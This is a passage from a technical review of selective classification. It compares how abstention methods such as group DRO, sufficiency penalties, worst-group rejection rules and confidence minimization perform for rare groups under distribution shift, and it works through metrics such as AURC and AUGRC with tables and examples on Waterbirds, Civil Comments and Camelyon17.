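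With standard training, the evidence that abstention helps less on text that mentions an identity is much stronger for some identities than for others. For comments that mention white people, the error rate at full coverage was about 25%, which is 19.9 points above the background rate. At 70% overall coverage it was still about 12%, or 11.4 points above the background rate. (Surana also says that this group's error rate never fell below 14%, which is hard to reconcile with the 12% figure.) The group-agnostic reference would have reached about 4%, so this result agrees with the earlier experiments on standard models. But for comments that mention women or men, the error rate fell below 1%, at least as low as in the reference.

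The "white" group is also harder to begin with. Judging from the published percentages, about a third of its 276 test comments are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Its labels are debatable too. One comment that calls people in Charlottesville "Nazi scum" is labeled non-toxic, so the standard model's toxicity score of 0.88 counts as a confident mistake, and no confidence threshold can remove many such mistakes.

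Surana also reports that the standard model was badly calibrated on every identity, with calibration error ranging from 0.039 for the largest group (566 comments) to 0.144 for the smallest (83 comments). Some or most of this disparity may be sampling noise, because with 15 bins even perfectly calibrated probabilities can have a measured error of roughly 1/√n on n comments, which is 0.11 for 83 comments and 0.04 for 566. That explanation doesn't apply to the reweighted model, whose calibration error on "white" comments exceeded the background's by 0.232.

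### What could explain the conflict

The two experiments draw on the same collection of comments but differ in several ways.

| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 448,000, all with identity annotations | 200,000 sampled from 1.8 million |
| Test set | Comments on different articles | Random 10% |
| Training groups | Toxic or not, with or without a Christian identity | Toxic or not, for each identity and for the background |
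| Network | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Group DRO model kept | Best of three epochs by worst-group accuracy | Model after two epochs |
| Error measured in | Each combination of label and identity mention | Each identity, toxic and non-toxic together |
| Calibration | Not measured | Overall and for each identity |

Surana attributes the failure of abstention to the calibration error of 0.134, but that can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling the confidences changes the calibration error without changing the risk-coverage curve. The error rate rises only if the model ranks its wrong answers above its right ones, and calibration error doesn't measure that ranking.

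A shift toward the toxic label could cause both problems. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 comments non-toxic with a confidence of 0.88 and gets 2 wrong. It labels the other 10 toxic with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 4 wrong. The error rate is 6% at full coverage, but once the threshold passes 0.88, only the "toxic" answers remain and the error rate is 40%. The calibration error in this example is 0.12, close to the one Surana measured, and the model can still score most toxic comments above most non-toxic ones. Surana found that temperature scaling did not help. It would help little in this example too, because the "non-toxic" answers are underconfident and the "toxic" ones are overconfident.

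His measurements are consistent with such a shift. For the three identities he examined, group DRO raised the toxicity scores of 68–76% of the non-toxic comments. It also scored 1.5–3.3% of them above 0.99, which the standard model never did, but that is only two to six comments per identity.

The group weights may explain the shift. Surana notes that the background still had 83% of the weight after he reduced the step size from 0.01 to 0.001. Training therefore hardly concentrated on the identity groups, though that is the purpose of group DRO. The 83% covers both toxic and non-toxic background comments. If most of it went to the toxic ones, which are rarer and probably harder, the network was trained as if toxic comments were far more common than 8%, and would overpredict toxicity everywhere.

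Some comments may also be in the wrong group. Jones and colleagues left out the many comments without identity annotations, but Surana sampled from the full collection. His background group therefore probably includes comments that mention an identity but that nobody annotated for it.

Plotting the curve separately for "toxic" and "non-toxic" answers would test the first explanation. Repeating the training with equal sampling from each group, and choosing the model by worst-group accuracy, would test the second. Until someone runs these tests, the study is better evidence that group DRO can go wrong in practice than that it is incompatible with abstention. The study also covers only one small network, and its confidence intervals reflect the choice of test comments, not differences between training runs.

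### Features that satisfy sufficiency

*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* trains the network to learn features that satisfy sufficiency, which means that once the features are known, a person's group gives no further information about the label. The paper proves that when sufficiency holds, abstaining more improves performance in every group. The method is also intended to reduce the gap between groups in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) at every coverage level.

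Its training penalty, which Shah and colleagues also use, relies on a separate predictor for each group, fitted to the features. It compares the probability of an example's true label under its own group's predictor with the probability under a randomly drawn group's predictor. The penalty is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the two are 0.9 and 0.6, the example contributes log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. If the group adds no information about the label given the features, the two predictors agree and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between refitting the group predictors and adjusting the features.

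The paper's experiments cover Adult, a dataset of census records, as well as CelebA, Civil Comments and CheXpert.

Sufficiency protects against some changes in the mix but not others. If only the shares of men and women change, the probability of the label given the features stays the same, so a confidence that was correct remains correct. In Waterbirds, however, the association between background and label changes. If the group is defined by background alone, features that reveal the background satisfy sufficiency automatically, because knowing the group adds no information about the label. A background-only classifier therefore meets the criterion in the training data but still confidently mislabels every waterbird on land, because sufficiency applies to all birds on land together.

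The penalty may be stricter than the criterion here, because it takes the predictor fitted to birds on land and applies it to birds on water. This would discourage features that contain only the background. The paper's datasets do not include Waterbirds, so its results don't show whether this would be enough.

### Monotonic selective risk

For models that predict a number, Shah and colleagues define a criterion called monotonic selective risk, which requires that a stricter threshold never increase any group's mean squared error. They prove that sufficiency guarantees this under ideal conditions, and they propose two ways to approximate those conditions in training.

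The first method trains one network to predict both the average target and its variance, assuming normal noise, and adds the sufficiency penalty. The second method doesn't assume normal noise. It trains one network to predict the average and another to predict that network's squared errors. Its penalty compares squared errors instead of probabilities, to make the target's average and variance given the features similar in every group.

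The experiments tested the methods on medical costs for 1,000 patients, crime rates in 1,994 communities, and the test scores of infants in a childcare trial (IHDP). The minority groups were men among the patients, communities that are at least 20% Black, and boys among the infants. The table gives the area under the curve of error against coverage (lower is better), averaged over five runs.

| Data | Method | Minority, without penalty | Minority, with penalty | Everyone, without penalty | Everyone, with penalty |
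|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | First | 0.0442 | 0.0167 | 0.0371 | 0.0195 |
| Insurance | Second | 0.0175 | 0.0120 | 0.0142 | 0.0099 |
| Crime | First | 0.0345 | 0.0296 | 0.0075 | 0.0079 |
| Crime | Second | 0.0442 | 0.0375 | 0.0101 | 0.0117 |
| IHDP, treated | First | 0.3509 | 0.2849 | 0.3053 | 0.2435 |
| IHDP, control | First | 0.1983 | 0.1877 | 0.2041 | 0.2017 |

The penalty helped the minority in every comparison, but it slightly worsened the overall result on the crime data. The datasets are small, though. There are only 139 treated infants, about 28 of them in the test set, and the standard deviation of the result for this minority is about 0.08, which is larger than the improvement. The clearest change in direction was on the insurance data. Without the penalty, the second method's error rose in both groups as it abstained more, but with the penalty the error tended to fall.

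Selective risk can be monotonic in each group without being monotonic in the population as a whole. In the earlier example with two groups, a system answers 90% of the inputs in one group with an error rate of 1%, and 50% in the other with an error rate of 40%. Its selective risk in an equal mix of the groups is 14.9%. If a stricter threshold reduced coverage to 30% in the first group and 45% in the second, and the error rates to 0.5% and 38%, both groups would improve. But the selective risk in the equal mix would rise to 23%, because the weaker group would now supply most of the answers.

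### Rejection rules for balanced and worst-group error

One can also keep the network fixed and change the rule that decides when to answer. *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) studies image datasets in which some classes are common (the head) and others have at most 20 training images (the tail). Its first objective adds a penalty c for each abstention to the balanced error, which is the average of the groups' selective risks.

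Chow's rule is not optimal for this objective. If the system answers few tail images, each mistake among them raises the tail's selective risk a lot, so the cost of a mistake depends on the rejection rule itself. For K groups, let α be K times the fraction of all inputs that belong to a group and get an answer. With p_y for the probability of class y and α_y for the α of its group, the best rule is:

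- predict the class with the largest p_y / α_y;
- abstain if this largest value is below Σ (1/α_y − μ_y) p_y − c, summed over all classes.

Each group has a constant μ that adjusts how often the system answers on images from that group. Suppose answered head images make up 80% of all inputs and answered tail images 10%. Then α is 1.6 for the head and 0.2 for the tail, so a tail class's probability gets eight times the weight of a head class's. An image with a probability of 0.7 for a head class and 0.3 for a tail class gets scores of 0.44 and 1.5, so if the system answers, it chooses the tail class.

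Narasimhan and colleagues apply this rule to the probabilities of an ordinary network. For each value of μ they try, they alternate between building the rule and measuring the coverage that determines α. With two groups, only one constant needs tuning.

The second objective replaces the average with the highest selective risk of any group, and a single rule may not minimize it. Suppose one rule has error rates of 10% on the head and 30% on the tail, another has 30% on the head and 10% on the tail, and both have the same coverage in each group. Each rule has a worst-group error of 30%, but picking one of them with equal probability for each input lowers it to 20%. Randomizing doesn't improve the balanced error, which is 20% for either rule and for the mixture. In general, each classifier-rejector pair is the best choice for one set of group weights, and the best compromise between groups can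 require mixing two such pairs. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a random mixture of at most K + 1 pairs is always enough.

Their algorithm for finding a mixture resembles group DRO, but it adjusts the rejection rule instead of the network. In each of T rounds, it raises the weight of groups with high error and finds a good pair for the new weights. Choosing one of the T pairs at random gives an objective within 2√(ln K / T) of the best possible, plus terms for estimation and optimization error. With two groups (K = 2), reducing the first term to 0.01 takes about 28,000 rounds. For a fair comparison with methods that don't randomize, the experiments used only the last pair, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

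The table gives the area under the curve of worst-group error against the fraction of images rejected.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, standard network | 0.883 | 0.685 | 0.162 |
| Chow's rule, network trained with DRO | 0.333 | 0.211 | 0.117 |
| Worst-group rule, standard network | 0.321 | 0.213 | 0.113 |

The new rule did about as well as retraining the network with DRO, and much better than Chow's rule on the standard network. On CIFAR-100, its area under the balanced-error curve was lower than either, at 0.287 compared with 0.325 for DRO and 0.509 for the standard network. The DRO results are also further evidence that confidence-based abstention can work after robust training. But the area depends on the height of the whole curve, so a low value doesn't prove that error falls as the system abstains more.

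Of the two objectives, only the worst-group error is an upper bound on the selective risk in every mix of groups. The balanced error can differ from the selective risk even in an equal mix, because it ignores how often the system answers each group. In the two-group example above, the balanced error is 20.5%, while the selective risk in an equal mix is 14.9%.

### Group labels and changes in the mix

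None of these methods needs to know an input's group at test time, but all of them need group information earlier.

| Method | Group information | Populations in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Jones and colleagues) | Group of every training example, and of validation examples to choose the model | Training and test mixes differ on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, but the averages use the training mix |
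| Group DRO (Surana) | Identities mentioned in every training comment | Random split with one mix |
| Sufficiency penalty | Sensitive attribute of every training example | Compares groups at each coverage level |
| Monotonic selective risk (Shah and colleagues) | Sensitive attribute of every training example | 80/20 split of one dataset |
| Balanced and worst-group rules (Narasimhan and colleagues) | Groups of classes, so the ordinary labels are enough | Same class proportions in training, validation and test |

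The last method has the lowest requirements only because its groups consist of whole classes. In Waterbirds, the probabilities of "waterbird" and "landbird" don't indicate the background, so the rule can't distinguish a waterbird on land from one on water. Training the network to recognize all four groups would provide this information, but would require the same group labels as group DRO.

Jones and colleagues come closest to testing group shift, because their results for each group show what would happen in other mixes of groups. But they didn't fix a threshold on one mix and then measure selective risk on another, and neither did Surana, Shah and colleagues, or Narasimhan and colleagues. Surana did apply his standard model to HateXplain, a collection of social media posts of which 31% are toxic. The AUC dropped from 0.940 to 0.564, only slightly better than chance. The source of the text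 and the definition of toxicity changed along with the groups, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change in mix.

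## Benchmarks that compare many methods under shift

Group DRO and similar methods need group information. Most research on abstention doesn't use it and is aimed at finding a confidence score that works well on any dataset. In large comparisons, simple scores computed from a network's ordinary outputs do about as well as most elaborate ones. But these comparisons mainly cover blurred images, new hospitals and new classes, and an average over a whole test set can hide a failure in one group. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) did test eight methods on Waterbirds. For all eight, the error rate at 90% coverage was roughly 10 to 18 times as high on the test mix of groups as on the training mix.

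### What the comparisons cover

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, bring together confidence scores from four research communities that had each used separate tests. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, look for scores that work with a network someone else has already trained. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive new scores from a classical result on hypothesis testing. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* has the widest scope, with 18 methods and 44 image and tabular datasets.

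| Study | Methods | Shifts | Breakdown of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | Softmax, dropout, distance and trained scores | Corrupted images, new subclasses, new classes | Dataset and kind of shift |
| Choi and colleagues | Confidence minimization and seven others | Corrupted images, new hospitals, later years, a spurious correlation (Waterbirds) | Dataset and test population |
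| Liang and colleagues | Raw-logit and softmax scores | Changed inputs and new classes, together with ordinary test data | Range of coverage |
| Heng and Soh | Likelihood-ratio scores and seven others | Sketches, renditions and corrupted images of known classes, product reviews, new classes | Dataset |
| *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks* | 18 methods | Out-of-distribution inputs | Five criteria, including the classes of rejected inputs |

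Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Heng and Soh used a dataset built around a misleading cue. None of the breakdowns in the last column separates waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. The check on rejected classes comes closest, but it can miss a large difference between groups. A method that abstained on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water in the Waterbirds test set would reject exactly half of each class, so the check would show nothing unusual.

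### The area under the risk-coverage curve

To rank dozens of methods, researchers usually reduce each risk-coverage curve to one number, most often the area under the curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. For the ten photographs in the first section, the AURC is 15.3%, the average of the selective risks in the ten rows. A confidence score that ranked the three mistakes last would have the lowest possible AURC, 6.5%. Random confidences would give 30% on average, the same as the error rate at full coverage.

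Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it measures the classifier and its confidence score together. On two image datasets, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class, separated right from wrong answers better than Monte Carlo dropout. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets.

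To compare confidence scores across classifiers with different accuracies, Heng and Soh also report a normalized version:

normalized AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (error at full coverage − ideal AURC).

It is 0 for a perfect ranking and about 1 for a random one. For the ten photographs, it is (15.3 − 6.5) / (30 − 6.5) = 0.38.

AURC depends heavily on the few most confident answers. If the mistake with confidence 0.91 moved from fourth place to first, AURC would rise from 15.3% to 33.7%, worse than a random ordering, even though the other nine photographs kept their order. A mistake in first place counts at every coverage level and makes up a large share of the answers at the lowest levels.

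Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each coverage level, it divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of inputs, instead of by the number of inputs answered. The AUGRC for the ten photographs is 11%, and it rises to 14% if the confident mistake moves to first place. Random confidences would give 16.5%, so by this measure the changed ranking is still better than random.

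AUGRC also has a simple interpretation. It is the chance that, of two inputs drawn at random, the classifier gets the first one wrong and is at least as confident on it as on the second. For a large test set with accuracy a and error rate e, this gives

AUGRC = e × (a × d + e/2),

where d is the chance that a random wrong prediction has higher confidence than a random right one. At 90% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.5% for a perfect ranking and 5% for a random one. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the methods on five of them.

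AUGRC suits a comparison over all thresholds, but like any measure that divides errors by the number of all inputs, it gives little weight to errors at low coverage. A hospital that plans to use a strict threshold cares about the error rate among the inputs the model answers. Liang and colleagues therefore report AURC over the low-coverage part of the curve as well as the whole curve.

### Equal averages with different worst groups

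AURC and AUGRC depend only on the order of right and wrong answers when sorted by confidence, not on the group each answer comes from. Two confidence scores can therefore have identical curves but perform very differently across groups.

For example, a classifier might label 100 photographs, 80 from a common group and 20 from a rare group, and get 8 wrong in each group. Two confidence scores rank these predictions. Right and wrong answers appear in the same order in both rankings, but the photographs in those positions differ. The table shows the results at 50% coverage.

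| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 46 right, 4 wrong | 46 right, 4 wrong |
| Common group | 39 right, 3 wrong | 42 right, 0 wrong |
| Rare group | 7 right, 1 wrong | 4 right, 4 wrong |
| Selective risk in the rare group | 12.5% | 50% |
| Selective risk, original mix | 8% | 8% |
| Selective risk, equal mix | 9.5% | 21.6% |

Scores A and B have the same AURC and AUGRC, so a benchmark that reports only the averages would rank them equally. They also have the same coverage in each group. But abstaining with score A lowers the rare group's error rate from 40% to 12.5%, while abstaining with score B raises it to 50%. If the two groups became equally common, score B would have more than twice the selective risk of score A.

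### Softmax response against trained methods

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks* sorts abstention methods into three families. Score-based methods, such as softmax response and ensembles, compute a confidence score from the outputs of trained networks. Learn-to-select methods, such as SelectiveNet, train a separate output that determines whether to answer. Learn-to-abstain methods add abstention as an extra class.

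Deep Gamblers belongs to the last family. It trains the network to maximize the average of log(s + r/o), where s and r are the probabilities the network assigns to the true class and to abstention, and o is a reward chosen by the developer. Moving probability from abstention to a class improves the objective on average only if that class is correct with probability above 1/o. Choi and colleagues used o = 1.4 on Waterbirds, so that probability must exceed about 0.71.

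Self-Adaptive Training starts with the true labels as training targets. After some passes through the data, it replaces each target with a weighted average of the old target and the network's prediction. If the network keeps assigning a low probability to an example's true label, the target for that label falls, and the loss pushes the network toward abstaining on that example.

In the comparison of 18 methods, most differences were not statistically significant, and the best choice depended on the criterion. Jaeger and colleagues found that none of the methods they took from the literature beat softmax response across the whole range of shifts. Softmax response, either plain or averaged over 50 dropout runs, usually ranked at or near the top for ordinary test data, corrupted images and new subclasses. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did better only on new classes, mainly those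 very unlike the training data.

Their results also show that a ranking on ordinary test data can reveal little about the ranking under shift. The table gives the AURC on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, labeled by whether they show a tumor. The convolutional network is a standard image classifier, and the vision transformer is a larger, pretrained one.

| Network | Confidence score | Training hospitals | New hospital data |
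|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Softmax response | 1.01% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional | Softmax response with dropout | 0.69% | 15.1% |
| Convolutional | ConfidNet | 0.50% | 13.2% |
| Convolutional | Deep Gamblers, abstention output | 0.41% | 21.8% |
| Vision transformer | Softmax response | 0.009% | 6.3% |
| Vision transformer | Softmax response with dropout | 0.005% | 30.4% |

For both networks, the best method on the training hospitals was the worst on the new data. ConfidNet beat softmax response on both populations in Camelyon17, but on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, its AURC was more than twice that of softmax response on both. Small differences in the table mean little because Camelyon17 results varied widely between training runs, which led Jaeger and colleagues to average ten runs of the convolutional network.

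These benchmarks do not establish which score is best for a rare group with a misleading cue. In the experiments on five datasets with spurious correlations, softmax response did worse than the group-agnostic reference on the worst groups, and a method can have that problem and still lead a benchmark. Softmax response beat other scores on average in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison did not measure it against a standard of equal treatment.

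### Scores from raw logits

Liang and colleagues keep the trained network but avoid the softmax. They propose two scores based on margins between the raw logits. Heng and Soh use a simple version, the logit gap.

With three or more classes, the logit gap and softmax response can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose one photograph has logits 4, 2 and 2, and another has 4, 2.5 and −5. The second ranks higher by softmax response (0.82 against 0.79), but the first ranks higher by logit gap (2 against 1.5). Doubling all the logits would change the softmax responses to 0.96 for the first and 0.95 for the second, reversing their order, but would leave the order of the logit gaps unchanged. Liang and colleagues regard this sensitivity to scale as a serious weakness of softmax scores, because the scale of the logits depends on details of training that have little to do with which predictions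 are right.

Numerical precision can also put softmax response at a disadvantage. 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities very close to 1 up to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions tie. With two classes, this happens once the logit gap exceeds about 17. Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding in 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Softmax response had an AURC of 0.35% with 32 bits and 0.095% with 64 bits. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each class, had an AURC of 0.15%, so it would have beaten softmax response at 32 bits but lost to it at 64.

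With two classes, softmax response and the logit gap rank inputs identically, apart from rounding. The gains that both Liang and colleagues and Heng and Soh found with many classes therefore don't carry over to an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds.

### Teaching a model to be unsure about its errors

Confidence minimization, the method of Choi and colleagues, uses a network's known mistakes to lower its confidence on similar inputs:

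1. Train a classifier on the training set in the usual way.
2. Run it on a labeled validation set from the same population, and separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong.
3. Continue training on the training set plus the correctly classified validation examples, with their true labels.
4. At the same time, train the network to give every class the same probability on the misclassified validation examples. In a two-class problem, the target is 0.5 for each class.
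5. Use softmax response as the confidence score and choose a threshold.

Steps 3 and 4 together minimize

(average loss on the labeled examples) + λ × (average loss against equal probabilities on the mistakes).

Choi and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on most datasets, including Waterbirds. The method needs no group labels, and the mistakes it uses come from the training population. If few of those mistakes come from a rare group, the network gets few examples of how it fails on that group.

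The Waterbirds experiment shows how few mistakes there can be to learn from. Choi and colleagues split the official training set into two halves with the same group proportions, trained the first network on one half, and kept the other 2,397 images for validation. At the 96.8% accuracy they report for images with these proportions, a network would get about 77 validation images wrong. Only 28 validation images belong to the smallest group. (The paper's appendix calls this group landbirds on water, but the sizes match waterbirds on land.) If the network misclassified 40% of them, as the network of Sagawa and colleagues did on test images from this group, there would be only about 11 mistakes from the group to learn from.

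Those 11 images can still have a strong effect, because the loss on the mistakes is an average over only 77 images. With λ = 0.5, each mistake counts about 30 times as much as one of the roughly 4,700 examples with true labels. If the network can't distinguish the 11 misclassified waterbirds on land from the other 45 in its training data, it minimizes the loss by giving the true label a probability of about 0.56 on all of them. A threshold of 0.8 would then reject the whole group, including the birds that the first network classified correctly. A network that memorized the individual images could avoid this, but it might make the same confident mistakes on new birds. Group coverage would show which of these happened, but Choi and colleagues don't report it.

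### Results on Waterbirds

The table shows Choi and colleagues' results after the group shift. The binary classifier is a small network that uses the softmax probabilities to predict whether the main network is right. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the validation set. The ensemble combines five networks. The last column is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is one minus the AURC.

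| Method | Accuracy, full coverage | Accuracy at 90% coverage | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 99% accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 84.3% | 88.2% | 60.9% | 27.5% | 94.4% |
| Maximum logit | 84.3% | 87.9% | 60.9% | 23.8% | 94.2% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 88.4% | 62.0% | 25.6% | 94.4% |
| Binary classifier | 84.9% | 87.5% | 59.8% | 24.2% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% | 27.9% | 94.7% |
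| Deep Gamblers | 85.1% | 88.6% | 67.3% | 29.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 86.0% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 34.4% | 95.1% |
| Confidence minimization | 86.5% | 89.5% | 66.5% | 29.8% | 95.0% |

Choi and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than the others under shift. On Waterbirds, it had the highest accuracy at full coverage and at 90% coverage. But Self-Adaptive Training had higher coverage at 95% and 99% accuracy, the settings closest to a strict limit on selective risk.

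Fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because, like confidence minimization, it learns from the validation labels. Softmax response and the maximum logit use a network that saw only half of the Waterbirds training set. At 90% coverage, confidence minimization gains only half a percentage point over fine-tuning, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.5 points. The evidence for confidence minimization is stronger on Camelyon17, where its area on new hospital data was 91.6%, compared with 84.8% for the next-best method, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the areas were 77.5% and 75.4%. On FMoW, a satellite image dataset with test images from later years, the ensemble came first with 79.5%, compared with 76.4% for confidence minimization.

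The choice of method mattered much less on Waterbirds than the change in the group mix.

| Softmax response | Error rate, training mix | Error rate, test mix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 3.2% | 15.7% | 4.9 |
| 90% coverage | 0.9% | 11.8% | 13 |

Confidence minimization had error rates of 0.8% and 10.5% at 90% coverage, also a ratio of 13. The ratio grows as the system abstains more, as in the theory section's example with normal margins. A user who judged either method on the training mix would expect about one wrong answer in a hundred but get more than ten.

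These figures use a separate threshold for each population, chosen to give 90% coverage. A user would normally keep the same threshold after the shift, and coverage might then fall. The experiment shows how much worse the risk-coverage trade-off becomes, but doesn't test whether a particular threshold still gives the coverage and risk it was chosen for. The paper's main text describes the shifted images as a group-balanced validation set, while its appendix describes them as the official test set. The discrepancy matters little for the comparison because the official validation and test splits have nearly the same group proportions.

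### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

A better result at 90% coverage can come from a more accurate classifier or from a better ranking of its mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the ranking against an ideal system that rejects all the wrong predictions first. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, the ideal system's accuracy at coverage c is

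1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The selective-classification gap is the difference between the ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy. For softmax response on Waterbirds, the ideal accuracy at 90% coverage is 100% on the training mix and 84.3/90 = 93.7% on the test mix. The gap grows from 0.9 to 5.5 percentage points under the shift.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Label noise that no classifier could predict.
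- A model too limited to represent the right answer.
- A confidence score that puts predictions in the wrong order.
- Random variation from finite samples.
- A remainder caused by imperfect training or a shift in the data.

They conclude that rescaling the confidences does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes how the inputs are ranked. Scores have to use more information about each input to improve the ranking, and the part of the gap caused by shift calls for robust training.

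For confidence minimization in the Waterbirds table, the ideal accuracy at 90% coverage is 86.5/90 = 96.1%, so its gap by this measure is 6.6 points, larger than that of softmax response. Its normalized AURC, calculated from the published areas, is about 0.32, compared with about 0.30 for both softmax response and Self-Adaptive Training. Confidence minimization therefore outperforms plain softmax response on this dataset because its classifier is better at full coverage, not because it ranks its mistakes better.

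A single gap for the whole test set can't show whether the ranking fails everywhere or only in the groups where the cue misleads. Suppose a Waterbirds network classifies 60% of waterbirds on land correctly and answers 80% of them. An ideal ranking within the group would give 60/80 = 75% accuracy on the answered images. If the actual accuracy on those images is 62%, the group's gap is 13 points. That barely affects the overall gap in a population where the group makes up 1.2% of the images.

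### Selection by likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh start from the question of what an optimal ranking would be. Let p_right(x) be the density of inputs like x among those the classifier gets right, and p_wrong(x) the density among those it gets wrong. Their score is the ratio

p_right(x) / p_wrong(x).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on hypothesis testing, implies that no other rule accepts fewer wrong predictions while rejecting the same share of right ones. The score is Chow's rule in another form, because multiplying the ratio by the classifier's overall odds of being right gives the odds that it is right on x. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, its overall odds are 4 to 1, so an input with a ratio of 2 has odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% probability that the prediction is right.

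Nobody knows these densities, so Heng and Soh estimate them from labeled examples. The version with the fewest assumptions uses nearest neighbors:

1. Run the classifier on labeled examples and store each example's features, the numbers the network calculates before its final layer. Keep right and wrong predictions in separate pools.
2. For a new input, find the k closest examples in each pool. Values of k from 25 to 50 worked best.
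3. Average the logarithms of the distances in each pool.
4. Subtract the average for the right pool from the average for the wrong pool. A high score means that the input is closer to past successes than to past mistakes.
5. Optionally, add a multiple of the logit gap, chosen so that neither part dominates. Answer if the total is above the threshold.

If the typical distance to the right pool is 0.5 and the typical distance to the wrong pool is 0.8, the score in step 4 is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.47.

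Another version fits normal distributions to the features of each pool, with a separate average for each class, and compares Mahalanobis distances. It works well only if the features are roughly normal, which is more plausible for networks trained as ordinary classifiers.

Heng and Soh tested the scores on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on EVA, a supervised image classifier, and on a language model trained on Amazon product reviews. The table gives the AURC, which for CLIP and EVA is averaged over several versions of ImageNet.

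| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 8.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% |
| Logit gap | 5.7% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | 5.9% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Nearest neighbors + logit gap | 5.0% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Normal distributions + logit gap | 5.1% | 3.9% | 13.9% |

The combined scores had the lowest AURC on images, but most of the improvement over softmax response came from the logit gap alone. On reviews, the best combination used softmax response instead of the logit gap and reached 13.6%, only slightly below softmax response by itself. These shifts change the inputs, not how often a cue is misleading, so the results don't show how the scores would perform on Waterbirds.

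### A rare group with few known errors

The likelihood ratio depends on the pool of mistakes, and a rare group may contribute very few. Heng and Soh prove that the nearest-neighbor score becomes optimal as both pools grow without limit and k becomes small relative to each. Waterbirds is far from these conditions. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so the training set would supply at most about five mistakes, too few for the method to find even 25 neighbors.

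A held-out validation set with the training proportions is better, but still small. The half that Choi and colleagues set aside would contain about 11 misclassified waterbirds on land. With k = 25, at least 14 of a new waterbird on land's neighbors in the wrong pool would come from other groups, even if the bird looked exactly like one of the known mistakes. Those neighbors may be far away, which increases the average distance to the wrong pool and makes the prediction look safer than it is. The right pool would contain more than a thousand landbirds on land. If the network's features mostly reflect the background, many of these will be close to the new bird, and the system will predict "landbird" with high confidence.

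A smaller k would help find the relevant mistakes but make the density estimates noisier. Using the official validation set would also help, since it has 133 waterbirds on land and might supply around 50 mistakes. But that set already has the test proportions, which a user wouldn't normally have before a shift.

Heng and Soh also tested their scores with less labeled data. With 0.1% of the ImageNet examples, about one image per class, nearest neighbors plus the logit gap had an AURC of 4.81% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 4.83% for the logit gap alone. With all the examples, it was 3.98%. The version based on normal distributions was more sensitive to having less data, and its AURC rose to 10.5% with 1% of the examples. These tests remove examples from across the whole dataset. Even the smallest sample would contain roughly 200 mistakes, since CLIP gets about 20% of ImageNet wrong. When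 a group is rare, the misclassified examples include few from that group but still many from the rest of the data, and an average over the test set may hardly change.

More data from the training population would solve only part of the problem, because the optimal ranking depends on the group mix. Suppose the features can't distinguish landbirds on land from waterbirds on land, and the network labels them all "landbird". The odds that such a prediction is right are 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1, in the Waterbirds training set, but 2,255 to 642, or about 3.5 to 1, in the test set. If a blurred photograph has 10 to 1 odds of a correct prediction in both populations, an ideal score ranks a clear photograph of a bird on land above it for the training mix but below it for the test mix.

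Heng and Soh point out that their framework covers shifted data, because the two densities can describe any mixture of ordinary and shifted inputs. But a score estimated from labeled training data reflects the training mix. A developer who has group labels and knows the new group proportions could reweight the two pools in the same way as calibration data. If the rare group has only 11 known mistakes, though, reweighting gives those 11 more influence without showing where the group's other mistakes lie.

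## Audits of which images a frozen model declines to answer

Sahoo and colleagues examined which images three frozen image-text models decline to answer, since an average over a test set doesn't show this. They applied the same confidence threshold to every image and counted the answers in each group. On Waterbirds, the models answered less often when bird and background didn't match. Using the maximum logit as the confidence score instead of the logit gap removed most of this imbalance, but overall error went up, and the benefit did not carry over to a second dataset.

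### Three models and one threshold

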